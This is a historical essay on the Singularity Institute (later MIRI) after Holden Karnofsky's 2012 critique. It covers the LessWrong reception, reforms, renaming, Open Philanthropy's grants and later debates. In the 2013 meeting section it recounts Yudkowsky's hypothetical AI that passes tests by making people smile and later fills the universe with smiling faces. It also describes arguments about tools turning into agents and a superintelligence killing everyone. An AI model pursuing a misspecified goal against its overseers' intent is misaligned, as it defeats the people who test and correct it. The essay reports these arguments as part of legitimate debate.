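Karnofsky's post, published on 11 May 2012, soon became the highest-scoring post in the history of LessWrong, a site full of the institute's supporters. Readers eventually gave it 323 points and Muehlhauser's reply 71. Yudkowsky upvoted it as soon as he saw it. Muehlhauser wrote that he would now laugh harder than ever when people described LessWrong as a cult around Yudkowsky that suppressed dissent.

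The reception is good evidence against that description, though weaker than he made it sound. One reader said a real test would have been a post that Yudkowsky dismissed and other members defended. A second argued that earlier critics without Karnofsky's standing had made similar points in the site's less prominent Discussion section, where few people noticed them. Readers voted down several of the second reader's comments, and one said he did so because the commenter had got facts wrong. Someone else replied that users voted down weak arguments more heavily when they were also unpopular, and another commenter gave an example from a different discussion, where two similarly rude comments had scores of +10 and −7.

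An exchange under the post showed a different problem, which was that at least one member had been afraid to contradict Yudkowsky even though members could do so without being punished. Yudkowsky denied having deleted Roko's post in 2010. Wei Dai found a copy of the comment in which Yudkowsky had announced the ban, and Yudkowsky withdrew the denial, saying that he had little trust in his own memory. Another member then admitted to having remembered that comment all along but kept quiet because Yudkowsky's use of capitals suggested that he would not take correction well. Yudkowsky wrote that he found it hard to accept how much more his words could hurt people now that he had some standing.

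Commenters disagreed about whether Karnofsky had changed any minds. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, a separate discussion of his organisational complaints, the first response was "Harsh but true", and somebody added that Muehlhauser had agreed with most of the complaints before the post appeared. One commenter thought the post only summarised what regular readers already believed. Another, who had come to the site for its philosophy and often heard there that giving to the institute was a good idea, disagreed. This reader had no settled opinion of the institute before and found Karnofsky very persuasive. The commenter who saw the post as a summary probably underestimated its effect, because people who had never taken part in the site's arguments about the institute had the most to learn from it.

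The institute's answers were less well received. Wei Dai thought that Muehlhauser's list of improvements, which included a strategic plan and a new website, could read as if "not being completely incompetent" were something to boast about. He also thought Yudkowsky's first comment implied that the institute had found only two critics worth taking seriously in its history. Nick Beckstead suggested that staff who kept meeting poor criticism should conclude that they needed to explain their arguments better. Muehlhauser agreed with Beckstead and said he was embarrassed by the institute's past and had not meant to boast.

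When Muehlhauser's full reply came out in July, one reader called it a dry paper, complained that it referred readers elsewhere for more information at least ten times, and contrasted it with Karnofsky's readable post. Muehlhauser had mentioned a forthcoming series by Yudkowsky on open problems in Friendly AI. The reader who had been unsettled by the institute's vague descriptions of its research accepted the series as a credible promise, but was still troubled that the work was at an early stage after more than a decade.

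Another reader wrote that anyone who claims to be exceptionally good at turning donations into a safer future needs exceptional evidence. Yudkowsky objected that important claims are not necessarily improbable. Ordinary physics predicts that carbon dioxide should warm the planet, for instance, and nobody needs extraordinary evidence for that merely because the consequences are large. His objection is correct about the danger from AI, but the reader doubted the institute's ability to reduce that danger, and no law of physics makes that ability likely.

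Muehlhauser asked whether answering critics at length was a mistake. He suspected that most supporters give because they feel warmly towards a charity, and that every detailed statement is another chance for them to disagree with something. A reader replied that the institute also wanted to raise the general standard of reasoning, and could hardly do that while relying on donors not to think too much.

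## Reforms from 2011 to 2013

The institute had begun to change before Karnofsky's post appeared. Almost immediately afterward, Muehlhauser published a long comment listing improvements, which he later included in his official response. Much of the list was routine administration that a well-run charity would take for granted. He acknowledged this, describing the institute as "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function". Outsiders could check some of the changes but had to take his word for the others.

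### The new managers

Amy Willey joined in December 2009, the month of the arrest over the theft. Muehlhauser credited Willey with creating a "real" board, which met monthly from February 2010, and with starting monthly financial reports that December. Willey also began tracking the Summit's costs, looked for sponsors, and helped cancel programmes that gave poor value. The Summit ran a surplus in 2010 even though income from events fell, which gives this account some outside support.

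Staff turnover was greater in the second half of 2011. Jasen Murray, whom GiveWell had interviewed that February, left at the end of the summer to pursue a business opportunity. In September the institute hired Louie Helm as director of development and Muehlhauser as a researcher, and in November it made Muehlhauser executive director. Within hours of his appointment, he asked LessWrong readers for questions. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, he said that Michael Vassar would keep the title of president but had proposed giving up his own salary. Muehlhauser also said he had thought he wasn't special enough even for an unpaid fellowship until Helm persuaded him to apply.

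One reader asked whether it would look bad to have a director who had just been an intern. Muehlhauser answered that the institute did not expect people to "pay their dues" and that it put them wherever they could do the most good. The appointment was still risky, since he had no management experience and had been reluctant to take the job. A commenter who approved of the choice could think of only one established organisation that would have handed control to someone with so little outside standing. Another commenter was less happy and thought influence had passed from careful thinkers who finished little to people who got things done and made the institute look prettier.

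The institute does not seem to have been looking for better managers, although one former insider recalled that the Visiting Fellows programme was partly meant to find them. Another participant had never heard of this, and said that the staff scored fellows on their LessWrong karma and conference papers and gave no points for improving the organisation. When this participant offered to help run the institute, someone replied that they were "too competent" for that and should start a business.

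### What an outsider could check

Muehlhauser set out his list as a series of contrasts between the institute before September 2011 and the institute in May 2012. These are the main ones, with a judgment on how far anyone outside could confirm them:

| Change | Before September 2011 | May 2012 | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic plan | None | Approved by the board and on the website | Yes |
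| News of its work | Very little | Monthly progress reports and three question sessions | Yes |
| Introduction for newcomers | The Sequences or an academic chapter | *Facing the Singularity*, in plain language | Yes |
| Website | Out of date and hard to navigate | A new one nearly ready | Yes, once it opened |
| Papers | Very few with peer review | More due in 2012 than in all earlier years | Yes, by waiting |
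| Bookkeeping | Staff ignored the accountant's advice | Consultants advising, and a search for a bookkeeper | Partly, from later accountants' reviews |
| Bank accounts | Nobody noticed the theft in time | Fewer accounts, with three or four people checking | No |
| Donor database | None, or a broken one | A complete one | No |
| Cost of projects | Almost no detailed tracking | Spreadsheets that the board could see | No |
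| Supervision | Little, and no work logs | Regular meetings, and logs that the director read | No |

The changes that only staff could see gave sceptical donors no new reason to give. They still had some value, since a donor database helps a charity raise money and work logs might show a director that a project has stalled.

The strategic plan was the most useful of the public changes. Muehlhauser had spent more than a hundred hours on it as an intern, talking to everyone in the organisation. Karnofsky complained that its goals were too vague to measure. Many were, but the plan also contained a few commitments that people could hold the institute to. One was to move most of the rationality training into a separate organisation, which the institute did. A July 2012 LessWrong post, "Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan", reviewed the institute's progress on the plan.

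Muehlhauser's forecast about papers was less accurate. MIRI's current publication list dates its first three journal articles to 2012, but it has only six papers in journals, conferences or books from that year, compared with fourteen from all previous years. He was therefore right about journals but wrong about peer-reviewed work as a whole, unless one thinks the earlier conferences reviewed papers too laxly to count.

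He had also changed his mind about journals more than once. In March 2011, before he joined, he urged the institute to publish in them because this would impress donors, make the institute more credible, save it from answering the same questions repeatedly and help other researchers understand the problems. A month later, in the Bay Area, he decided the effort was mostly wasted. In the video he explained that more people read a good blog post than a journal, that most of the work comes after an article is accepted, that reviewers dislike ideas that sound strange, and that publication takes from four months to two years. He offered the Polymath Project as a model. The mathematician Tim Gowers had invited anyone to help solve a problem on his blog, and 27 people solved it in 37 days, writing 800 comments.

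Muehlhauser said that the institute had already worked this way on decision theory, though more slowly. But Gowers and several of his helpers were eminent mathematicians, and other mathematicians could check their proof. The institute's blog posts did not have that kind of reputation behind them, which mattered to critics, so it needed referees more than Gowers did. By May 2012 Muehlhauser was again offering peer-reviewed papers as a sign of progress, and had hired the philosopher Rachael Briggs to explain timeless decision theory for a leading philosophy journal.

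Muehlhauser planned to write a dozen papers by directing remote collaborators, who would do 80% to 95% of the work. A researcher in the discussion objected that universities give that level of support to people who have already made breakthroughs. Muehlhauser replied that some donors liked his earlier papers and thought the topic was the most important in the world. But he agreed that his papers barely counted as original research, since they mostly clarified other people's ideas. The institute would have to hire somebody else to produce new ideas about Friendly AI, and the people it approached kept refusing, including two in the previous three weeks.

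GiveWell had asked in 2011 what the institute would do with more money, but had not received a plan. Alexander Kruel asked the new director, Muehlhauser, what he would do with $10 million or $100 million. Muehlhauser said he would probably present the case for the institute's mission in person to the world's best mathematicians, physicists and AI researchers, offer good salaries to those he convinced, and hire administrators of the kind who ran the Manhattan Project. This answered Kruel's question, but it would not have told an ordinary donor what another $1,000 would buy.

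### Had the institute lacked money or attention?

Yudkowsky added a note under the list saying that the improvements could not have happened without more funding than the institute had in earlier years. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed, pointing out that the strategic plan, progress reports, donor database and staff dinners had cost very little. He had written a list of open research problems in 16 hours. Other items, such as the website and better bookkeeping, cost less than things the institute had already paid for, including Goertzel's AGI research and apartments for visiting fellows.

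Luke Muehlhauser attributed the institute's problems to "a gap in general rationality" rather than a lack of money. When he became director, he called the institute's official advisers. Most were pleasantly surprised, and he said a typical response was "Nobody from SingInst has ever asked me for advice before!" He admitted that as an intern he, like others on the staff, had felt uncomfortable suggesting that anyone donate, because he could see the institute from the inside and "it wasn't pretty". By May 2012 he was comfortable asking for donations.

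A reader asked if this wasn't strong support for Karnofsky's complaint that the staff had a poorly grounded belief in their own rationality. In response, Muehlhauser wondered whether people at the institute were good at reasoning about distant and abstract subjects but ordinary at practical ones, and whether they reasoned any better in general than someone who had kept a small business going for five years. Another reader worried that if the institute had ignored the basics in a field with good introductory books, it might also have ignored the basics when it disagreed with mainstream AI researchers.

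Yudkowsky then explained that he had not meant to blame everything on a shortage of money. "I didn't have the ability to run this organization, and knew this," he wrote. He had hoped others would run it while he did research or wrote the Sequences, but they had not managed it either. Donations had kept the institute running until it found Muehlhauser, and let it pay him to stay before anyone knew he would become director.

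This argument is better than his first, though it still describes luck more than planning. The tasks were cheap, but somebody had to want to do them, and that person needed a salary. A commenter noted that the improvements came several years after the money, and suggested that idle resources had attracted talent as well as "parasites", meaning the thieves. Somebody close to the institute estimated that the staff had spent between 400 and 1,800 hours on earlier attempts at a strategy document, and had dropped each one because it was taking too long. If the estimate is right, Muehlhauser was wrong to think that nobody had tried to plan, but the institute had also had enough staff time to write a plan all along.

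David Gerard, who had watched several charities develop, was more forgiving. He wrote in the discussion that many begin as a "tax-deductible band of conspirators" and take years to become professional organisations, and that the changes look obvious only afterwards. His examples were the Wikimedia Foundation, its British counterpart (whose first version folded), and a music industry association in Western Australia. He concluded that the institute had been normal, or at least "not unusually dumb". Muehlhauser had said that nearly everything on his list came directly from a beginner's guide to running a nonprofit, so Gerard (2012) wrote a blog post urging people to read it. Yudkowsky replied that he had read the book in 2000, while founding the institute. Gerard took this to mean that the institute had lacked someone with Muehlhauser's drive.

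Gerard's comparison is a defense of the managers but not a reason to support the charity. He began his blog post by observing that most such groups are incompetent and fail, and he added that failing charities tend to linger, burn out good people and sometimes harm their own cause. Another commenter guessed that the institute had been about average among nonprofits that people start but well below average among those that survive, and that most of its peers died because they had no backer like Peter Thiel. Good management also could not show that the institute's research would succeed. One critic argued that anyone can learn proper accounting from a book, but that no book explains how to do important new research and most groups that attempt it achieve nothing.

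### A smaller mission and a new name

Critics had long been confused about what the institute was for. In the video, Muehlhauser defended the rationality work on the grounds that nobody can run trial versions of an intelligence explosion, so people have to reason well about it beforehand. He also thought the work had helped raise money, with Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story bringing in perhaps a fifth or a quarter of the institute's 2011 summer fundraiser. But he accepted that many people saw no connection between rationality and AI risk, and he wanted a separate organisation so that donors could support either cause without the other. This became the Center for Applied Rationality. Once it sold the Summit in December 2012, the institute had given up the two activities that had most often led outsiders to mistake its purpose.

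The institute gave up its name in the same deal. MIRI (2013) announced on 30 January that it had agreed to the change when Singularity University bought the Summit, to stop people confusing the two organisations. Two LessWrong users described this confusion. One was puzzled that a friend in the Bay Area knew many people at the institute, because none of the names were familiar. The friend meant the university. The other found that academics often could not tell the two apart, regarded the university's $25,000 course as some sort of scam, and thought less of the institute for it. Correcting them did little to help, because insisting on the difference between two bodies with nearly the same name made the speaker sound like a member of a quarrelsome splinter group.

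The institute chose the name "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" after some market research, and kept its stated mission. Researchers had said that they might feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name, and had warned that an organisation's work can change. MIRI therefore wanted a name as bland as a university department's, and gave the Santa Fe Institute and Stanford's AI laboratory as models. It was responding directly to the complaint that it looked like a movement. However, the sale required a new name anyway, so the change is weak evidence that the institute would have dropped the word "Singularity" unprompted.

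The new website opened at the end of February. MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) explained that the design reflected a shift from "movement-building" to technical research, which Karnofsky had said the institute neglected. The site had a transparency page and a list of the top contributors, which showed that Thiel was paying for much of the work. Readers previously had to learn this from a newspaper.

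The shift was real only if the research changed too. In November 2012 the institute held a week-long workshop on logic, probability and reflection, which MIRI (2013) later counted as its first. The four participants were Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, and two Google employees, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. Three of the four worked elsewhere, which was new for a group that critics had called insular, although Herreshoff was an old colleague of Yudkowsky's. The short mathematical reports of 2013 came out of the same change of direction.

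### Why not start again?

Muehlhauser had answered Karnofsky's idea of a donor-advised fund by arguing that the institute, despite its "bad reputation", already had donors, staff and experience that a new group would lack. In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, he wrote that experience mattered because the cause was unusually difficult to work on. Few people care about events so far ahead, and the danger is hard to picture and reminds people of science fiction and apocalyptic religion. He added that the strategy is far less certain than for a charity that hands out bed nets, and that hardly anyone is qualified to do the research.

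The institute's experience was a weaker reason to keep it than Muehlhauser implied, since he had just said publicly that it had spent eleven years without consulting its advisers. Its donors and staff were a stronger reason. Very few people then wanted to fund or do this work, and a new charity would have had to recruit most of them from the old one, along with their reputations. Renaming the institute kept the donors and gave Muehlhauser part of the benefit of a fresh start, because a mathematician who came across MIRI in 2013 would not immediately think of Kurzweil. But the old arguments on LessWrong remained online for anyone who looked up Yudkowsky.

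## How the verdicts were later revised

Karnofsky's judgment changed the most, and he kept talking to the institute after declining to recommend it. In October 2013, nine months after the institute became MIRI, he arranged a meeting with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science there, joined him. MIRI (2014) published a list of their disagreements and a 62-page transcript.

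### The meeting of October 2013

Karnofsky began by admitting that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often told each other that the institute had a bad strategy, although he did not really know what it was doing or why. He wanted to know three things:

- whether the institute meant to build its own Friendly AI or to publish research for anyone to use
- whether the technical problems it had chosen would matter in either case
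- whether it was trying to attract the right people

Yudkowsky answered that nobody else was working on the problem and he did not expect that to change, so the institute would have to. It would gather people who could identify the theoretical problems, raise money to pay them, hold workshops, and leave the rationality community to the Center for Applied Rationality. He had little hope that handing finished results to a careless AGI project thirty years later would work, because he thought its builders would need to have worked on safety from the beginning. Muehlhauser added that some questions of strategy could be answered only by trying to design safe systems, and that mathematics attracted cleverer people than strategy did.

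This was a clearer plan than GiveWell had heard in 2011, but the discussion revealed a misunderstanding about the research. Much of the institute's recent work was about the obstacle that Löb's theorem poses for a machine that rewrites itself. Yudkowsky said he did not think this was a big obstacle to AI, and that it might never come up. He valued the problem because he could state it precisely enough for other people to start working on it. Steinhardt had heard him say this several times and had always thought he meant that the obstacle was small, not that it might be no obstacle. A well-defined starter problem is a sensible way to recruit mathematicians, but outsiders were bound to judge the papers by their relevance to AI.

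The deepest disagreement was about testing. Yudkowsky imagined an AI whose goal is to make people smile. At first it can do this only by making them happy, and it passes 10,000 tests. Later it becomes powerful enough to fill the universe with smiling faces, and does so. Steinhardt and Amodei thought that a machine with such a crude goal would fail long before it became powerful. Yudkowsky replied that the machine understood the difference between a smile and happiness, and that the programmers had misunderstood the machine. In his view, a machine with a false belief, such as that objects fall upwards, will soon run into trouble, but a machine with a bad goal will observe nothing that shows the goal is wrong.

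That is a good reason to expect a machine's goals to be harder to get right than its beliefs. It makes testing hopeless only if the machine becomes powerful suddenly, since otherwise people could notice small failures and learn from them. Yudkowsky said he would be much more optimistic if he expected a series of gradually worsening AI disasters, but he did not expect one.

Karnofsky still thought people should leave the hardest problems until they had better AI to help with them. He also thought the problem was too big for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained, and had to become an academic field "like string theory". Yudkowsky said he would like that plan more if he could see how everyone could learn to build a Friendly AI without somebody building an unsafe AGI several years earlier.

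They also disagreed about whether academics could do the work. Yudkowsky had noticed that people who proposed designs for a Friendly AI almost never asked how their designs might fail, as a computer security expert would. Karnofsky thought this only showed that these people did not yet take the subject seriously. Amodei pointed out that all of Yudkowsky's evidence for his unusual skill came from Friendly AI, a subject whose importance was part of the dispute. He asked for an example from another field and did not get one.

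In the transcript MIRI published with the summary, Yudkowsky also said that neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical connections, had "lost". Steinhardt replied that they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky then distinguished the newer networks from the old ones, and said people now preferred methods with theoretical justifications and transparent internals. But neural networks later became the basis of nearly all advanced AI, and their internals are not transparent. In the same conversation, Yudkowsky correctly predicted that developers would put performance ahead of understanding.

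### What Karnofsky took back

Karnofsky had moved to San Francisco that year and begun to meet people who worked on machine learning. In 2012 he had assumed that experts had strong but unstated arguments against the institute. His new acquaintances told him that their colleagues mostly had no interest in the subject, or feared that discussing it would make them look unserious. These colleagues did not seem to have particular reasons for dismissing the danger.

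Karnofsky skimmed Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* before it came out in 2014 and found its message very similar to the institute's, though more clearly and carefully put. Karnofsky would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or ridicule the book. Instead it won a good deal of praise, and Stuart Russell, the textbook author, agreed that giving machines the right goals was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing, and he saw no AI researcher using his argument about tools. A conference on AI risk in early 2015 convinced him that the hidden counterarguments did not exist.

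Karnofsky (2016) announced the change on 6 September 2016 in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, a summary of his longer essay *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He had changed his mind about the danger from AI, the people who had introduced him to it, and how far he should trust ideas that nobody can test by trial and error.

On AI, Karnofsky now thought the danger was real and that he had misread the experts' silence. The subject belonged to no established field, so no one was clearly an expert on it, and he knew of nobody who had clearly thought about it more than Bostrom and the institute's staff. This correction was sound, because a lack of endorsements counts against an idea only if qualified people have examined it. The new rule is risky, though, because people with bad ideas can also say that experts have not engaged with them. To guard against this, he still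 refused to bet on unusual ideas until he had investigated them thoroughly.

He also became less confident about tools. Reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding it for good results, seemed to make agents easier to build than tools, and modern neural networks were very hard to see inside. He had known in 2012 that both were possible but thought them unlikely.

Karnofsky first heard of the institute's views through early effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He began meeting people from this circle, including Vassar and Shulman, in 2007. He had seen AI as their "strange obsession" but now regarded their interest in it as an early insight. Shulman's reasoning had particularly impressed him. Conversations such as the one in MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014) had also persuaded him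 that the institute's staff were usually prepared to argue that the key events had a probability of at least 1% or 10%, rather than relying on tiny chances of vast benefits.

The third change was more general. Karnofsky had believed that good ideas mostly come from trial and error, so he distrusted any charity that could not work this way. His staff then looked at 100 claimed successes in the history of philanthropy and found more impressive ones than he had expected, some of them with little feedback of this kind to learn from. He was also struck by how many conclusions Jeremy Bentham had reached by simple reasoning that later generations accepted, such as equal rights for women and the abolition of slavery. This is weak evidence, because thinkers who turned out to be right are more likely to be remembered. Karnofsky considered that objection but thought it could not explain everything,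 because some of these thinkers had been right about many different subjects.

He kept much of his old view. He still thought it unwise to back an idea only because it was logical and had no obvious flaw, and he believed that much of the effective altruism movement gave too little weight to feedback. He also thought that someone with little time to study the question could very reasonably give to GiveWell's recommended charities, and he rejected the argument that nobody who cared about future generations could rationally do so.

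He also did not withdraw his criticisms of the institute's management. He said the institute had improved since 2012 and had dealt with some of them, especially its lack of focus, which implies that he still thought they had been fair. His account of Bostrom's book also supports his old complaint that the institute had explained itself badly. He did not think he had been stubborn or had missed the basic logic, since he had discussed the arguments at length with people who believed them. But he accepted that others had learned more in the same time and had rationally disagreed with him.

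### The grants

By 2016 GiveWell Labs had become the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker that was still part of GiveWell. It became independent in 2017 and has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Its money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists the 2011 interview, the conversations with Tallinn and the 2013 meeting among the discussions behind its interest in AI. The institute had therefore helped persuade its best-known critic to take up its cause before he agreed to fund it.

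The first grant came on the day Karnofsky published his essay. MIRI (2016) described it as the largest grant the institute had ever received, and three bigger ones followed:

| Year | Amount | Period | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | The institute's early work on the problem, despite strong doubts about its research |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | A very favourable review by one machine learning researcher |
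| 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | The combined judgment of a committee |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | The combined judgment of a committee |

Before making its first grant, Open Philanthropy had specialists read the institute's research, a step Karnofsky had not taken for his 2012 assessment. The institute submitted five results from the previous 18 months that it considered among its best. At Open Philanthropy's request, it favoured work by newer staff, so that the reviews would show what an extra researcher might contribute. Four technical advisers (Amodei, Steinhardt, Paul Christiano and Christopher Olah) divided the written papers among themselves, and eight outside academics also wrote reviews. Daniel Dewey, who ran the AI programme, spent about 100 hours trying to understand why the research mattered, and the group then met for a day.

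Several people involved in the evaluation already had connections to the institute or to Karnofsky. Amodei and Steinhardt had argued with Yudkowsky in 2013, while Christiano had worked with the institute and was the most optimistic about it. Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, had defended giving to existential-risk projects in the comments on GiveWell's 2010 post, and by then shared a house with Karnofsky. Karnofsky disclosed this in his essay and thought his social circle had played only a small part in changing his mind. The eight outside reviewers are a better check on any bias, and they were no more enthusiastic than the advisers.

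Open Philanthropy reported that the reviewers had found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with one notable exception. It compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers also strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to AI that transformed the world within twenty years. AI has since advanced rapidly through deep learning, which makes this their most damaging finding.

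The institute had predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made progress. The prediction was candid and correct. It also left donors unable, as they had been since 2010, to tell good work that outsiders misunderstood from work that was not very good.

Open Philanthropy gave the institute $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year that would have let it grow as fast as it could. It chose this amount because the reviewers might be wrong, and because it wanted more people working on AI safety in more varied ways. It also credited the institute with writing about the problem in depth as early as 2001, when very few others did. The advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that it deserved some support for this alone. In 2012 Karnofsky had asked what the institute had achieved. Its early writing was one answer, though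 neither he nor the institute could have been sure of that then.

Open Philanthropy had reservations. It believed that the institute's undiplomatic communication had often made AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or afraid that working on it would associate them with the institute. The graduate student who wrote as multifoliaterose had made the same complaint in 2010, based on the reactions of a few acquaintances. Open Philanthropy gave no figures either, but its staff and advisers knew many more AI researchers. It also noted that only one of the institute's researchers, a recent hire, had much practical experience of machine learning.

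The next grant came a year later and almost exactly equalled the total donations the institute had received from 2010 to 2013. By then, the unpublished result among the five had become a paper on "logical induction", a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) explained that a researcher whom the machine learning community regarded as outstanding had reviewed the paper very favourably. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical because of its other advisers' opinions, but it now thought there was a much stronger case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

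This reasoning resembles the "tiny chance" argument that Karnofsky rejected in 2012, except that an independent reviewer had now examined the work and thought the chance was not tiny. One favourable review is still a narrow basis for $3.75 million, and Open Philanthropy said it would not normally make such a grant for that reason alone. It was also less worried about appearing to endorse the institute, because it had since made several other AI safety grants.

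After that, a committee set the amounts. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* and on its page for the 2020 grant that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before. According to MIRI (2020), $1.46 million of the 2020 grant came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, and Open Philanthropy expected to cover about 60% of the institute's budget for two years. In 2012 Karnofsky had thought that a donor would probably help the institute's mission more by withholding money. By 2020 the organisation he ran was funding most of the institute's work, though it was still not convinced by the research.

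The institute itself later stopped relying on that research and turned to policy and public outreach, according to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024). One reader welcomed the change as rational and humble because technical work could not keep up with AI, so people would have to slow AI down. The institute no longer asks donors to fund work based on the theory that the 2016 reviewers doubted, though this does not prove those reviewers right, since research can also fail because time runs out.

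### The 2012 objections after nine years

In late 2021 a LessWrong reader asked how Karnofsky's 2012 post had held up, having noticed some of its objections in new debates between Yudkowsky and other AI safety researchers. One reply pointed out that Karnofsky had changed his mind, and that things could go wrong in many more ways than he had expected in 2012. Gwern thought that events had confirmed his essay on why tools turn into agents. His example was military drones. Officials had promised that a human would always authorise an attack, but there were already reports of drones attacking people in Libya on their own. He also thought that language models had made tools and agents harder to tell apart, because the ability to act like an agent seemed to appear in any capable system unless somebody worked hard to keep it out.

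Astral Codex Ten, a blog that discussed one of those debates, reported a similar change of mind. Its author had once found the case for tool AI convincing. He imagined a perfect version of a text predictor like GPT-3 and asked what would happen if somebody had it continue a story about a malevolent superintelligence. To predict each step correctly, it would need an accurate model of the superintelligence, and connecting that model to the outside world would take little extra work.

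The LessWrong reader had also asked whether GiveWell had been right about the organisation, which is harder to settle. Nobody knows what the institute would have done with a GiveWell recommendation in 2012. As Karnofsky expected, it did not produce a Friendly AI or an accepted theory of one. But he had also doubted that its essays and conferences would do much good, and by 2016 he credited the people around it with bringing the danger from AI to wider attention.

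### Old charges in new books

Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported that Karnofsky had joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its safety strategy. The company's president, Daniela Amodei, is his wife, and her brother Dario is the chief executive. Dario took part in the 2011 call that Karnofsky and Tallinn published, and he reviewed a draft of *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, though he did not necessarily agree with it. Two of the institute's early sceptics were therefore now helping to run a company that builds some of the most capable AI agents in the world, although Karnofsky had worried in 2012 that the institute would encourage people to build agents.

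By then the institute wanted nobody to build superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser as its head, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argued that developers cannot choose what modern AI will want, because they grow it by training instead of designing it piece by piece, and that a superintelligence made this way would kill everyone. They called for an international halt. Like the 2010 paper, the book gave no date, but it was far more certain about the result, so Yudkowsky and Soares can no longer answer critics by saying they claim little.

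Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, had published *More Everything Forever* that April. He treats the hopes and fears of Silicon Valley, including Yudkowsky's, as an ideology of salvation through technology and questions the expertise of the people who promote it. The title covers two of the three "superlatives" that Dale Carrico had listed in 2007, limitless abundance and limitless life. Émile Torres was making a similar comparison with religion in 2026.

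Becker improved on Carrico in one respect, because he also made claims that evidence can bear on. He holds, for example, that exponential trends run out and that intelligence is not a single quantity that a machine can keep increasing. The rapid progress of AI has not refuted these claims, but it has made the subject much harder to dismiss as science fiction.

His target was also more powerful, because by 2025 people who talked about superintelligence ran some of the richest companies in the world, and it mattered much more if their beliefs were unfounded. This is a good reason to examine those companies, but it applies less to the institute than it would have in 2000, when Yudkowsky wanted to build a superintelligence as quickly as possible. The institute was now trying to stop the companies, and it did not promise paradise to people who joined it.

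The criticism of Yudkowsky's credentials has lost more of its force. He still has no degree, but in May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics the following year, joined Amodei and hundreds of others in signing a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Yudkowsky had guessed in 2008 that strangers would require roughly this level of backing for the warning. The signatories' agreement makes his schooling a poor reason to reject the danger, but it doesn't support his near-certainty of disaster or show that the institute's research was good.

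In 2012 a donor who wanted a second opinion on these points had almost nobody to ask. AI safety researchers now work at the large companies and in universities, and most of them take the danger seriously. Many also think that Yudkowsky is too sure their methods will fail.
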